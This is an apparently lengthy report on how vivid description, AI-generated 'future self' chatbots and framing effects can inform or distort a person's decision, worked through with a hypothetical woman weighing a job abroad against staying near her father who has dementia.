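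Sennett suggests sorting desires into three groups instead of two. Desires that facts would alter are irrational, those that facts would create or strengthen are rational, and those that facts would leave unchanged are neither. If Mara's dread stays the same whatever she learns about her father's illness, it belongs in the third group. The facts give her no reason to trust the dread, but they don't show it to be irrational either.

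### Why no description is ideally vivid

Brandt's definition assumes there is an ideally vivid way to represent the facts. David Velleman challenged this in a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good". The same facts can be represented in several ways that may move the same person differently. Mara could look at a chart of her father's memory scores, read a doctor's summary or read the scene at the door. All three might be accurate, and she might feel little at the chart and cry at the scene.

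This is a serious problem for Brandt, who wanted to define what is good for someone as what they would desire after the procedure. If the result depends on the medium, the definition gives more than one answer. Piper makes the related objection that Brandt has no standard for when a person has represented the alternatives adequately. Anything that failed to affect the decision can then be treated as irrelevant to it. If Mara never properly pictured her evenings abroad, Brandt has no independent basis for saying she should have.

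Someone judging a conversation needs less than Brandt did. Even if there is no ideal representation of the visit, the judge can check whether Mara reaches her conclusion only when she reads one particular version. Some versions also suit a given purpose better than others. A chart shows how fast her father is declining, but not much about what a visit would be like.

Don Loeb raised a similar difficulty in 1995 for theories that define a person's good by what they would want with full information. What people end up wanting may depend on how they receive the information, and the theories don't specify the right way to present it. Requiring equal vividness won't solve this, because Mara would still have to read one scene first, and the order may affect what she wants.

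Sobel's example of a careful ice cream tasting suggests a partial remedy. The organisers might have the tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards the answer they want. The tasting has found a taster's favourite if they prefer the same flavour in every order, but not if their preference reverses with the order. Mara can't clear the scene at the door from her mind, but she can leave a night between readings and begin with a different option the next day.

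Allan Gibbard objects in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vividly contemplating some facts makes judgment worse. A person who dwelt on what goes on inside other people's digestive systems might lose the desire to eat in company. Even if everything they pictured were accurate, it would be odd to conclude that they had been wrong to enjoy dinner with friends.

One can reply that the other guests' digestion is no part of what dinner is like for anyone at the table. That reply fits Sobel's reason for wanting people to be informed, but it doesn't cover every case. An honest official who has been offered a bribe might accurately picture the house the money would buy, and his honesty might weaken the longer he pictured it. The picture shows what the option would be like, and it misleads him only because it fills his mind while his reasons for refusing remain abstract.

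Something similar could happen to Mara in either direction. A page about changing her father's sheets at three in the morning might be accurate and relevant to staying, yet repel her so much that she stopped thinking about him at all. So the judge can't approve a vivid passage just because every sentence in it is true. Gibbard's objection shows that more vividness isn't always better, but it doesn't rule out vividness that fills a gap in someone's understanding.

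### Whether vividness is one thing

So far this report has used "vivid" for concrete, sensory and emotional detail alike. In *Imaginative Vividness*, Kind doubts that the word refers to anything definite when applied to mental images, and concludes that philosophers should not rely on it.

Psychologists have measured vividness for well over a century. In 1880 Francis Galton asked 100 men to picture that morning's breakfast table and describe its brightness, sharpness and colours. David Marks's questionnaire of 1973, which researchers still use, asks respondents to picture familiar people or scenes and answer 16 questions on a five-point scale. The scale runs from an image as vivid as normal vision to no image at all, only the knowledge that one is thinking of the object. Scores correlate with performance on some other mental tasks. But this doesn't show that the questionnaire measures vividness,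 Kind argues, because each person has to decide what the word means before answering.

Cornoldi and colleagues found six factors behind people's answers, including colour, richness of detail, well-defined shape and a rich context. Kind also describes Trudy Govier's proposal about David Hume, who wrote of the "force and vivacity" of ideas as though these were the same. Govier separates an idea's staying power from its clarity or detail. Mara might forget a detailed picture of an office by lunchtime but remember a hazy one of her father at the door for weeks.

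Philosophers who want to keep the notion of vividness have split it another way, into the accuracy of an image and the intensity of an experience. Accuracy explains how imagination can teach someone something, and intensity explains why a description can move them. A passage may have either without the other. If Mara wants to know whether her father's armchair would fit in her spare room, she needs an image with the right proportions, but she doesn't need to feel anything. A novelist who compared her father's silence to a house under snow might make her feel a great deal while telling her nothing about how he will be in the second year.

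Riley and Davies define vividness differently in *Vividness as the Similarity Between Generated Imagery and an Internal Model* (2023). In their view, an image is more vivid the closer it is to the person's own internal model of the thing. If so, equally long descriptions won't give Mara equally vivid images. She has known her father's hallway all her life, so a line about the coat hooks may be enough for her to picture it vividly, whereas several paragraphs might not do the same for the foreign office. Her model of the hallway might also be outdated, so that she very vividly pictures it as it was before he put labels on the doors.

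The judge therefore does better to ask which details are accurate and whether those are the ones that produce the feeling. The judge can't settle this by giving the scene a single vividness score and comparing it with a limit.

### How far vivid detail sways people

In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory research on whether vivid information persuades people more than dull information, and found surprisingly little evidence that it does. Concrete wording often had no more effect on judgments than dull wording, and adding pictures often made no difference. Individual case histories tended to outweigh statistics, but the two differ in more than vividness. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vivid material might matter mainly when it competes with duller material for attention. If so, a reply containing one long scene and one flat sentence would be more worrying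 than a reply that was vivid throughout.

In a much-cited experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, another read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa, and a third read both. The first group gave $2.38 on average, the second $1.14 and the third $1.43. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut donations by about 40%. In another experiment, teaching people that they tend to give more to identified victims reduced gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to the victims described by statistics.

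Those results would suggest that a few figures can make a moving story much less powerful. But when Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated two of the studies with 1,004 Americans online, participants intended to donate about the same amount whether they read about an identified child or about statistics, and explaining the supposed bias made no difference. The donations were hypothetical, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, the replication was far larger than the original experiments, and it gives good reason not to assume that one named child will move people more than statistics.

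Who the reader is may matter more than how vivid the text is. *Who Believes the Hype?* (Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman, 2011) reports two experiments that varied how vivid the information for investors was while keeping its positive or negative tone the same. The vivid wording mainly influenced investors who held contrarian positions, meaning they were betting against the market. However, *Beyond the Obvious* (Pham, Meyvis and Zhou, 2001) found across four studies that people with vivid mental imagery were rarely influenced more than others by vivid information.

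None of these experiments involved a decision like Mara's, but they do give a reviewer reason not to assume that a paragraph changed her mind just because it was moving and she changed her mind. She might have done so because of the flight prices. Her leanings before and after reading are better evidence, especially if she recorded them at the time.

### Four checks on vivid detail

A judge can check whether vivid detail is accurate, whether it comes with a stated probability, whether the rival options are described in comparable detail, and whether the conclusion it supports stays the same when the format changes.

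The overall impression a passage leaves should be accurate, as well as each sentence. For each detail, the judge asks whether it comes from evidence about this person, from what usually happens in such cases, or from the assistant's invention. A scene needs some invented details, and they are often harmless. But every specific detail makes the exact scene less likely while making it easier to believe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Mara's father won't recognise her on a visit. If he would take her for someone from the clinic in half of those cases, and offer her tea in half of the cases where he does, the scene as written has a 2.5% chance of happening. The judge also checks whether the details are relevant. Gibbard's dinner guest may picture digestion accurately, but that doesn't show what dinner will be like.

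The assistant should state how likely the outcome is, over what period, and who made the estimate. "He might not know you" could describe almost any probability. If nobody knows the chance, the assistant should say so or give a wide range. It should also say how likely the same outcome is under the other option. Otherwise a reader may see something that could happen either way as a drawback of one option.

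Comparable detail means describing the rival options, and the good and bad outcomes of each, with the equal vividness Brandt demands. The judge can begin by counting words, but word counts are only a rough measure, because a reader may picture a familiar kitchen more vividly from a short line than an unfamiliar city from a long paragraph. A better check is to ask Mara what she can picture under each option and have the assistant add detail where she can't picture anything.

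Stability across formats means that the conclusion should not depend on a single way of presenting the same information. Mara could read the scene, a plain paragraph and a table of the chances on different days, changing the order. She could also change the point of view. Vogt notes that people considering a long-term choice imagine it from the inside, as others would see it, and as it might look at the end of their lives, and thinks that none of these views is automatically the best one. (Some chatbots now speak as the user's older self, which supplies only one of them.)

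A motive that disappears when Mara reads the plain version has failed this check. The scene may have moved her through feeling alone, or the plain version may have left out something only the scene could teach her. She can try to tell which by rereading the plain version after she has understood the scene. If the scene taught her something, the sentence "he may not recognise you" should now mean more to her than it did before, even without the hallway and the tea. If the sentence still leaves her unmoved and only rereading the scene brings back the dread, her motive probably came from how the scene was told. This isn't conclusive, because people can also lose an understanding they once had.

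### Redoing Mara's reply evenly

Suppose Mara asks her father's doctor about the visit home in the second year. The doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that her father won't know her, and a 90% chance that he will know her but repeat himself and tire quickly. The assistant wrote about 400 words on the first outcome and one line on the second: "Of course, he may still know you perfectly well." It described neither her life at work abroad nor her life if she stayed.

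Apart from the invented details, nothing in the page is inaccurate, since her father might well behave like that. The trouble comes with the probabilities. Suppose Mara rates the two visits on a scale from −10 to +10, and gives −8 to the visit where he doesn't know her and +5 to the one where he does. With the doctor's figures, the average is 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 5, or +3.7. If the long scene leads her to treat the two outcomes as equally likely, the average drops to −1.5. She now dreads a visit that, by her own ratings, she has more reason to look forward to. The chance of his not knowing her would have to be above about 38% for the average to fall below zero. (People don't need to put their feelings on a single scale to deliberate well, as Williams insisted. The numbers only show how much a mistaken probability can change.)

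In a balanced version, the assistant states the chances first and then describes each kind of visit in about 120 words. In nine visits out of ten, her father says her name at the door, asks twice when her flight leaves, and falls asleep during the film they always watch. In the tenth, he mistakes her for someone from the clinic and offers her tea.

The assistant then does the same for staying, including information from the doctor that the first reply left out. The illness will progress whether or not Mara takes the job, and on any given visit in the second year, the chance that her father won't recognize her is about 10% either way. So the scene at the door doesn't show what she would lose by going, because it could also happen if she kept her present job and drove across town to see him.

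| Second year | Chance on each visit | First reply | Even reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes, and he knows her | 90% | 9 words | about 120 words |
| Goes, and he does not | 10% | about 400 words | about 120 words |
| Stays, and he knows her | 90% | nothing | about 120 words |
| Stays, and he does not | 10% | nothing | about 120 words |

By leaving, she would lose time with her father. If she flew home four times in the second year, she could expect him to know her on an average of 3.6 visits. If she stayed and saw him 50 times, she could expect him to know her on 45. This comparison lacks the scene's vivid detail, but it bears directly on her wish to be with him while he still knows her, and it may well be a stronger reason to stay than the scene was. An ordinary week in the new job deserves an equally concrete description, including the work she would do on a Wednesday morning and who, if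 anyone, she would have dinner with.

Mara might read the corrected reply and still turn down the job, but she would be doing so for a better reason. If she leaned towards staying only after reading the first version, and towards going after reading the balanced one, the judge has good evidence that the imbalance influenced her.

### When equal vividness misleads

The even version can mislead too, because two scenes of 120 words each can make a 10% outcome and a 90% outcome seem about equally likely. Brandt asked for vivid probabilities as well as vivid outcomes, which is harder than matching the scenes. The assistant could describe ten arrivals at the door in quick succession, nine of which begin with Mara's father saying her name. It could also divide the words in proportion to the chances, with 216 for the likelier visit and 24 for the other, but then Mara might never grasp what the unlikely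 visit would be like. Stating the chance before and after each scene is a reasonable compromise, though a reader may still remember only the scene.

Some unlikely outcomes deserve more detail than their chances would suggest. Vogt's friend with the heart condition needs someone who has thought about the emergency. If there were a 2% chance that Mara's father would leave the gas on with nobody near enough to help, she would need to know in detail what could be done about it. Describing the other 98% of evenings, when he makes toast and goes to bed, at the same length would add nothing. The assistant should then say that it is helping her prepare, so that she doesn't judge the likelihood of the danger by the length of the passage.

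Equal treatment can also go wrong when the reader knows one option much better than the other. Mara has spent hundreds of evenings with her father and has never lived in the other city. If the assistant describes both at the same length, her father will probably still be far more vivid to her than the job. The assistant might do better to give most of its detail to the job, since her memory already supplies detail about her father.

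But the assistant may know very little about the job. If it invents a sunny office and friendly colleagues so that the two sides match, the passage fails the check on accuracy. It can instead describe the job in less detail, tell Mara why, and suggest that she speak to someone who works there.

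## Evidence from conversations with AI-generated future selves

Some researchers have built chatbots that simulate an older version of the user, usually by about thirty years, and tell the user invented details about how their life turned out. These conversations are the closest tested example of an AI making a person's future vivid to them.

### How a system builds an older self

The method comes from *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024). The system first asks users about their lives so far, including the people who matter most to them, a turning point, a low point and something they are proud of. It then asks what they would like their career, finances, family and daily life to be like at 60. An image model adds wrinkles and white hair to a photograph of the user. A language model writes a "future memory", a life story told as if by the user at 60, and the chatbot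 draws on it in conversation.

The model makes up much of that story. In one example, a user said they hoped to teach biology in Boston, and the model invented memories of helping a struggling student pass the course and of a field trip to a nature reserve. The instructions to the model also set the outcome in advance by describing the 60-year-old as "successful" in the chosen career and able to give "definitive advice". Users do learn beforehand that they will be chatting with a simulation, and the instructions for its opening messages briefly mention that the future might be different.

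Pataranutaporn and colleagues assigned 344 people aged 18 to 30 to talk to an AI version of their older self, talk to an ordinary chatbot, fill in a questionnaire about their lives without any conversation, or only answer the study's surveys. On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.68 in the older-self group and rose by 0.21 in the survey-only group. The older-self group also gained 0.42 points in future self-continuity, which measures how connected people feel to their future self and how vividly and positively they picture it. Filling in the questionnaire alone produced about half that gain. The conversations had no significant effect on optimism, self-reflection or insight, and the study didn't ask anyone to make a decision.

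### Choosing between simulated lives

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to decisions people were facing. Its participants were 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28. Each named an important decision for the coming year that they were unsure about, put it as a choice between A and B, and said which way they were leaning. Education accounted for 37% of the decisions, careers for 26% and relocating for 17%. One participant was choosing between law school and starting a family.

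This system animated the aged portrait and gave it a clone of the participant's voice. It could add a suitable background, such as a clinic for someone who had become a doctor. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a life story for each option and spoke as the older self. Participants talked with the older self for at least seven minutes and could ask about regrets, relationships and work.

One group met an older self who had chosen A, and another met one who had chosen B. A third group met both, in whichever order they liked. A fourth group met both, plus a third older self who had chosen an option C devised by the model. For instance, someone torn between medicine and engineering who had written about a passion for teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering. People in the control group thought the decision through in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready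 to continue.

| Older selves shown | People | Moved to | Share who moved | Share in control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | 39 | B | 15.4% | 5.3% or 2.7% | 0.054 |
| A and B | 38 | A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | 40 | C | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the older selves had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The results for a single older self don't meet that threshold, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues call them marginally significant. In the group that met only A, seven people out of 38 moved towards A, compared with three out of 37 in the control group. That is about double the rate, but a difference of only four people. The paper also gives two different control figures for B, and only the lower one fits the control group's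 total of 10.8%. The study is therefore weak evidence that showing people one future steers them towards it.

There is stronger evidence that meeting both older selves unsettles people. Thirteen of the 38 people in that group changed their minds, eight towards A and five towards B.

The result for option C looks the most striking, but it is hard to interpret because the control group had no comparable option to consider. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the researchers only asked those participants whether they would choose a path they hadn't considered before. Many people might warm to a specific suggestion based on their own interests, even if it came in one typed sentence. To find out what the older self added, the researchers would have needed a group that only read the suggestion. Decision scientist Simon van Baal told Science News that the new option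 might tap people's deeper desires or manipulate them into following a bad path. He pointed out that companies can attract customers to inferior products just because the products are new.

Continuity with the future self rose in every group, including the control group, where it went from 3.80 to 4.16. Changes in continuity, sense of agency and conflict about the decision didn't differ significantly between groups. So the older selves changed what some people chose, but there is no good evidence that they made people feel closer to their future selves or less torn than thinking alone did.

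### Text, voice and video compared

Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), whose paper shares the short title *Future You* with the 2024 study, asked whether the form of the older self matters. They divided 92 people aged 18 to 40 into four groups of 23. One group typed messages to their older self, another heard it in a clone of their own voice, and a third talked to an animated portrait with that voice. The control group talked to a general chatbot with a neutral voice and a still face.

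After adjusting for starting scores, continuity was 0.60 points higher than in the control group with text, 0.74 with the animated portrait and 0.76 with voice. The portrait produced the largest gain in how vividly people pictured their future selves, at 1.08 points, but text produced 0.86. The three forms didn't differ significantly from one another, though with 23 people in each group the study could easily have missed a small difference. None of them reliably did better than the control group on hope, motivation, anxiety or how similar people felt to their future selves.

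A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that Mara's assistant had little influence because it only wrote text. The results also depend on the control group. Older selves increased continuity more than an impersonal chatbot did, but in the life-paths study they did no better than having people think about a decision on their own. Together with the 2024 questionnaire result, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from thinking about one's future at all. Albrecht and colleagues concede that their generic chatbot may not have been an ideal baseline.

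The researchers also found that people who thought the conversation was more persuasive tended to have larger increases in continuity, with a correlation of 0.39. They treat persuasiveness as one measure of a conversation's quality, alongside realism, trust and engagement, and included it in the scores when they compared Claude 4 with three other language models in simulated conversations. But they also ask when persuasive conversation helps people explore who they are and when it manipulates the stories they tell about themselves.

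### Better understanding or a persuasive story

Suppose a participant in the life-paths study was leaning towards a job, talked to an older self who had gone to graduate school, and then came to prefer graduate school. The conversation may have helped them understand what that life would be like and how well it suited what they already cared about. Or they may have treated a made-up success as evidence that graduate school would go well for them.

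Some of the ratings seem to favour the first explanation. On average, participants gave 5.85 to the older self's reasoning and assessment of its life, 5.70 to its sense of meaning and purpose, 5.33 to its appearance and 5.01 to its emotional side, so they don't seem to have been swayed only by seeing their own aged face. But the top-rated category covered concrete achievements, and the paper's example is an older self who has published 15 papers, earned tenure and built financial security. A 20-year-old can't know any of that, so the model had invented most of what participants valued most highly.

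The researchers also looked for traits and opinions that predicted who would switch, and found that ratings of vividness and realism didn't. People who found the conversation persuasive, and people who began with a stronger sense of agency, were somewhat more likely to change their minds, but neither result reached the usual standard for statistical significance. The agency result is weak evidence against the idea that the older selves mainly pressure people who feel powerless. People who switched also reported weaker intentions to act on their choice. They may still have been thinking it over, or the conversation may have swayed them only briefly.

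The most useful missing measure is how likely participants thought they were, before and after the conversation, to get tenure or be happy in the career. Someone who thought tenure more likely after talking to a tenured older self would have mistaken the story for information. If their estimate stayed the same but they now said they would enjoy the daily work even without tenure, that would suggest they understood the career better.

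The study would also have benefited from one group given the same life story as a plain summary, and another that talked to an older self for whom the choice had gone badly. Van Baal would have liked the control group to talk to a real person, because people usually do that when they face a hard decision.

The study also did not follow people up to see what they did. Two trials on other subjects give reason for caution about lasting effects. *Interacting with an AI-generated Future Self to Promote Healthy Food Choices* (Enkmann, Beermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the 2024 system that talks about diet, with prompts designed to produce vivid and positive scenes. *Chatbot-Based Future-Thinking Interventions For Reducing Impulsivity and Promoting Healthier Dietary Choices* (Enkmann, Beermann and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a preregistered trial with 381 people,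 in which talking to a future self had no effect on impulsivity or food choices.

*Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 321 students in the Netherlands. Some spent three weeks interacting with an avatar of their future self, on a phone or in virtual reality, while the others only set goals. The avatars made the future self more vivid at first, but some of the gain had faded six months later. Students who used virtual reality met more of their weekly goals, but neither version significantly reduced impulsivity or self-defeating behaviour.

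These trials mostly concerned temptation, where people often know which option they would rather have chosen. Mara doesn't know which option she prefers, and even a brief influence could affect her decision if she has to answer the employer that week.

### One future or several

A person who meets only the older self who chose A gets a detailed, happy account of A and has to imagine B unaided. They might move towards A even if the conversation taught them nothing about how the options compare. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* stresses that the researchers designed the older selves not to offer suggestions. That restraint matters less than it seems to, because meeting a contented older self who had taken the job would itself suggest to Mara that she should take it.

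Showing several futures is fairer, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend it as the default. But their system used the same list of hopes for every life story and wrote each one so that the choice turned out well. If Mara met one older self who had gone abroad and another who had stayed, each would probably have the career, friendships and peace of mind she asked for in the questionnaire. Much of the difference between the two lives would come from the model's guesses. Comparing them could show her which kind of good life appeals to her more, but not which choice is more likely to lead to a good life.

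Science News reports that the researchers left out bad outcomes because imagining a negative future can increase distress. That precaution is sensible in an experiment with strangers online, but in Mara's case it would leave out much of what she needs to think about, since she could regret either going or staying.

The study let participants choose the order in which they met their older selves, but this doesn't remove the effect of order on each person. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether participants tended to side with the older self they met last.

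### The case for talking to an older self

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate how long both successes and setbacks will affect them, partly because they focus on a single feature of the future and neglect the rest of life, and partly because they forget how well they will cope. Mara might be making both mistakes if she can think only of the visit when her father doesn't recognise her. An older self who remembered that visit, along with the friends and work in her life at the time, could correct her without giving her any new fact about dementia.

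Older techniques, such as writing a letter to one's future self, depend on how well a person can imagine that self. The chatbot supplies much of the detail, so it could help people who find imagining it hard. It also starts by asking what they care about, as Williams's account requires. If an option C comes from someone's passion for teaching, they might have reached it themselves with more time.

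The philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices suggests that false details might not always matter. Chang argues that in a truly hard choice neither option is better overall, yet each leads to a very different life. More information can't settle such a choice, so people have to ask which kind of life they can commit to. Science News gives the example of choosing between caring for ageing family and pursuing a high-flying career, which is close to Mara's situation. If Chang is right, Mara could use an older self as she might use a character in a novel, to find out whether she could live as that woman does. Chang is also developing a chatbot for hard choices, but it takes people through how their options might turn out for better or worse.

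### When an invention sounds like a memory

Unlike a novel, an AI-generated future self can have the user's own face and voice and claim to know how her father died. Suppose Mara's older self says of her father, "He knew me right up to his last Christmas." That is still uncertain, and Mara's decision may depend on it. A forecast could include the doctor's estimate that he will fail to recognise her on one visit in ten, but a memory has no obvious place for a probability, because people don't normally remember things as 90% likely to have happened. The sentence would therefore fail the check for a stated probability even if it turned out to be true.

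Poonsiriwong and colleagues insist that their AI-generated older selves are simulations, not prophecies, and they want systems to keep reminding users of this. Such reminders help, but Mara can't tell from a general notice that this is "one possible future" which parts came from her questionnaire, which are typical of people in her position and which the model made up. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that an inaccurate picture of the future could harmfully influence what people do now.

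The details a model invents for a future self may also be skewed in ways that a single user can't see. The behavioural scientist Adrian Camilleri described preliminary research to Science News in which a chatbot advised hypothetical people with higher incomes to dream big, and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and aim for stability. If a model makes similar assumptions when it writes life stories, two people with the same hopes could get very different future selves because one of them earns less. The psychologist Anne Wilson worries instead that a chatbot might reinforce fantasies a person can't attain.

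Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest letting users flag or rewrite anything that feels wrong. That would work for things Mara knows well. She could say that she would never have moved into a flat without a garden, or that her father doesn't talk like that. But she couldn't correct a false account of how his illness progressed, because she doesn't yet know how it will progress.

Another approach is to draw on real people's lives. *JobMate*, the system in *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (2026), bases each character on a career story that someone has posted publicly, and shows the original post beside the conversation so that users can check what the character says. Mara could talk to a character based on someone who worked abroad while a parent had dementia. That person's father might have declined faster than hers will, or they might have had a brother living nearby, but she could read their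 post to see how their situation differed from hers.

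## Checking whether a new frame reveals or hides something

When the assistant offers Mara "two years out of forty" in place of "leaving him", both descriptions are accurate, so checking the facts won't show which serves her better. A new frame reveals something if it helps her notice a feature of the option that matters to her and that she had overlooked. It hides something if it makes her lose sight of a feature that matters to her, or if it changes her mind without teaching her anything.

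### Equivalent and non-equivalent frames

Two frames are logically equivalent if neither could be true without the other. If 90% of patients survive an operation, 10% die, and anyone who knows one figure can work out the other.

"Leaving him" and "two years out of forty" each describe something the other omits. Mara would still be leaving her father if the post were permanent, and a colleague whose parents were dead could take the same job for two years out of forty without leaving a parent behind. Mara could therefore have a good reason to feel differently after hearing the new phrase. It is harder to see what reason anyone could have for changing their mind between "90% survive" and "10% die", which mean the same thing.

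### The disease and surgery experiments

People choose differently when the same options are framed differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain programme.

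Each student saw only one version, so the experiment couldn't show any one student changing their mind. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently with the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain scores the square root of the number of lives saved, and a loss scores minus the square root of the number lost. Saving 200 people for certain then scores about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 scores about 8.2. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 for certain scores −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 scores about −16.3. The certain programme therefore scores higher than the gamble when outcomes are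 described as lives saved, but lower when they are described as deaths.

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living rather than the probability of dying. Medical training evidently doesn't protect people from this effect. In a version for doctors that Statistics.com describes in *Puzzle*, 84% chose surgery after reading that 90% of patients survive the first month, compared with 50% after reading that 10% die in that month.

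*Numbers do not add up* points out that hopeful wording had opposite effects in the surgery and disease problems. It made surgery more popular, even though surgery carried the greater risk of an early death, whereas talk of lives saved made the students in the disease problem cautious. A judge therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether it pushed someone toward risk or caution.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified. Naming the treatments added information, since people could then draw on what they knew about surgery, so the two versions were not equivalent frames.

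### The standard view

On the standard view, a preference is irrational if it changes when a choice is reworded without changing its meaning. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to looking at two mountains. If which one looks taller changes as you walk, at least one of your impressions must be wrong, even if you can't tell which. They are fairly forgiving of such changes, since looking for other ways to describe every choice takes effort. But they think people want their preferences not to depend on the frame, and are often unsure what to do when they find otherwise.

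Comparing frames sometimes settles whether a new one reveals or hides something. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another group of 86 people saw the totals, they all chose the better pair.

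Equivalent wording can also show people a consequence they had ignored. *Rational framing effects* (Bermúdez, 2022) describes experiments by Magen and colleagues on choices such as $5 today or $10 in a month. People became more willing to wait when the options were written as "$5 today and $0 in a month" and "$0 today and $10 in a month." The original wording implied the zeros, but apparently some people had not considered them. An assistant could similarly tell Mara what she would go without under each option.

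### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

In the disease problem, nobody knows which preference to give up, and some psychologists doubt that responding to wording is always a mistake. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logical equivalence is the wrong standard, because listeners learn from a speaker's choice of wording as well as from what the speaker said. Two frames are equivalent in the sense that matters only if listeners learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

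In one experiment, people rolled a black-and-white die six times and reported the result. When each color had come up three times, 83% of those whose die had only one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention whatever has turned up more often than they expected. A patient who hears that "10% of patients die" may therefore reasonably suspect that 10% is high for this kind of operation.

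Sher and McKenzie extended the idea to the disease problem in a later chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*. They described both programmes in terms of both lives saved and deaths, asked people which they preferred, and then asked them to describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Suppose a committee member initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to favour either programme. On hearing "200 people will be saved", the member should raise the probability that the speaker favours the certain programme to 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.48), or about 63%. On hearing "400 people will die", the member should lower it to about 27%.

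The evidence is strongest for simple descriptions of one thing, such as a success rate. Sher and McKenzie call their results on the disease problem preliminary, partly because their speakers usually described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem did not. Some simple cases also have another explanation, which credits people with less reasoning. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare it with Sher and McKenzie's account using minced beef, which people rate more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Shoppers might infer from "75% lean" that most beef is fattier, as Sher and McKenzie's account suggests, or they might just have pleasanter associations with the word "lean".

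Even a genuine hint may be about the speaker's interests. Tversky and Kahneman mention a debate over whether shops could pass on the cost of processing card payments. The credit card industry wanted the price difference called a cash discount rather than a card surcharge, because people mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount. A shopper who knew who had chosen the word "discount" could infer what the industry wanted, but would learn nothing about the price.

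### Bermúdez on valuing one option in two ways

Bermúdez accepts that most laboratory framing effects are mistakes. People tend to back down when someone points the effect out, and showing them both frames together reduces it. But he argues that someone can know that two descriptions fit the same act and still reasonably value it differently under each. His main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet is stuck without wind on the way to Troy. A prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis will send wind only if he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

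Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical" and thinks they can be rational because people see different reasons under different frames. Someone facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all the reasons, which requires looking at it in more than one way, and their preferences may then conflict. Agamemnon would have been more consistent if he had thought only about obeying the goddess, but he would have deliberated much less well.

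Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that these preferences carry an unspoken "other things being equal". People who prefer coffee to tea can consistently choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Similarly, Agamemnon generally prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, but once he has considered everything, he has a single preference about this particular death, however he describes it.

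Dohrn (2024) objects in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* that a preference has to be connected with what people do. When Macbeth deliberately kills King Duncan, we can say that part of him wished to keep faith with the king, but it is much less clear why we should say that he preferred to keep faith. His remorse could mean that his preference changed afterwards, or that the wish never went away.

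Bermúdez replies to critics like these that some reasons lose their force when a person steps back from the frame that brought them out, so the person can't always combine them into one overall preference. Dohrn asks whether this is only a fact about psychology, or whether the person would be neglecting something that deserved weight. The same question arises for Mara. If her reluctance to go fades when she stops saying "leaving him", she may have lost sight of what she owes her father, or the reluctance may have come from the harsh phrase.

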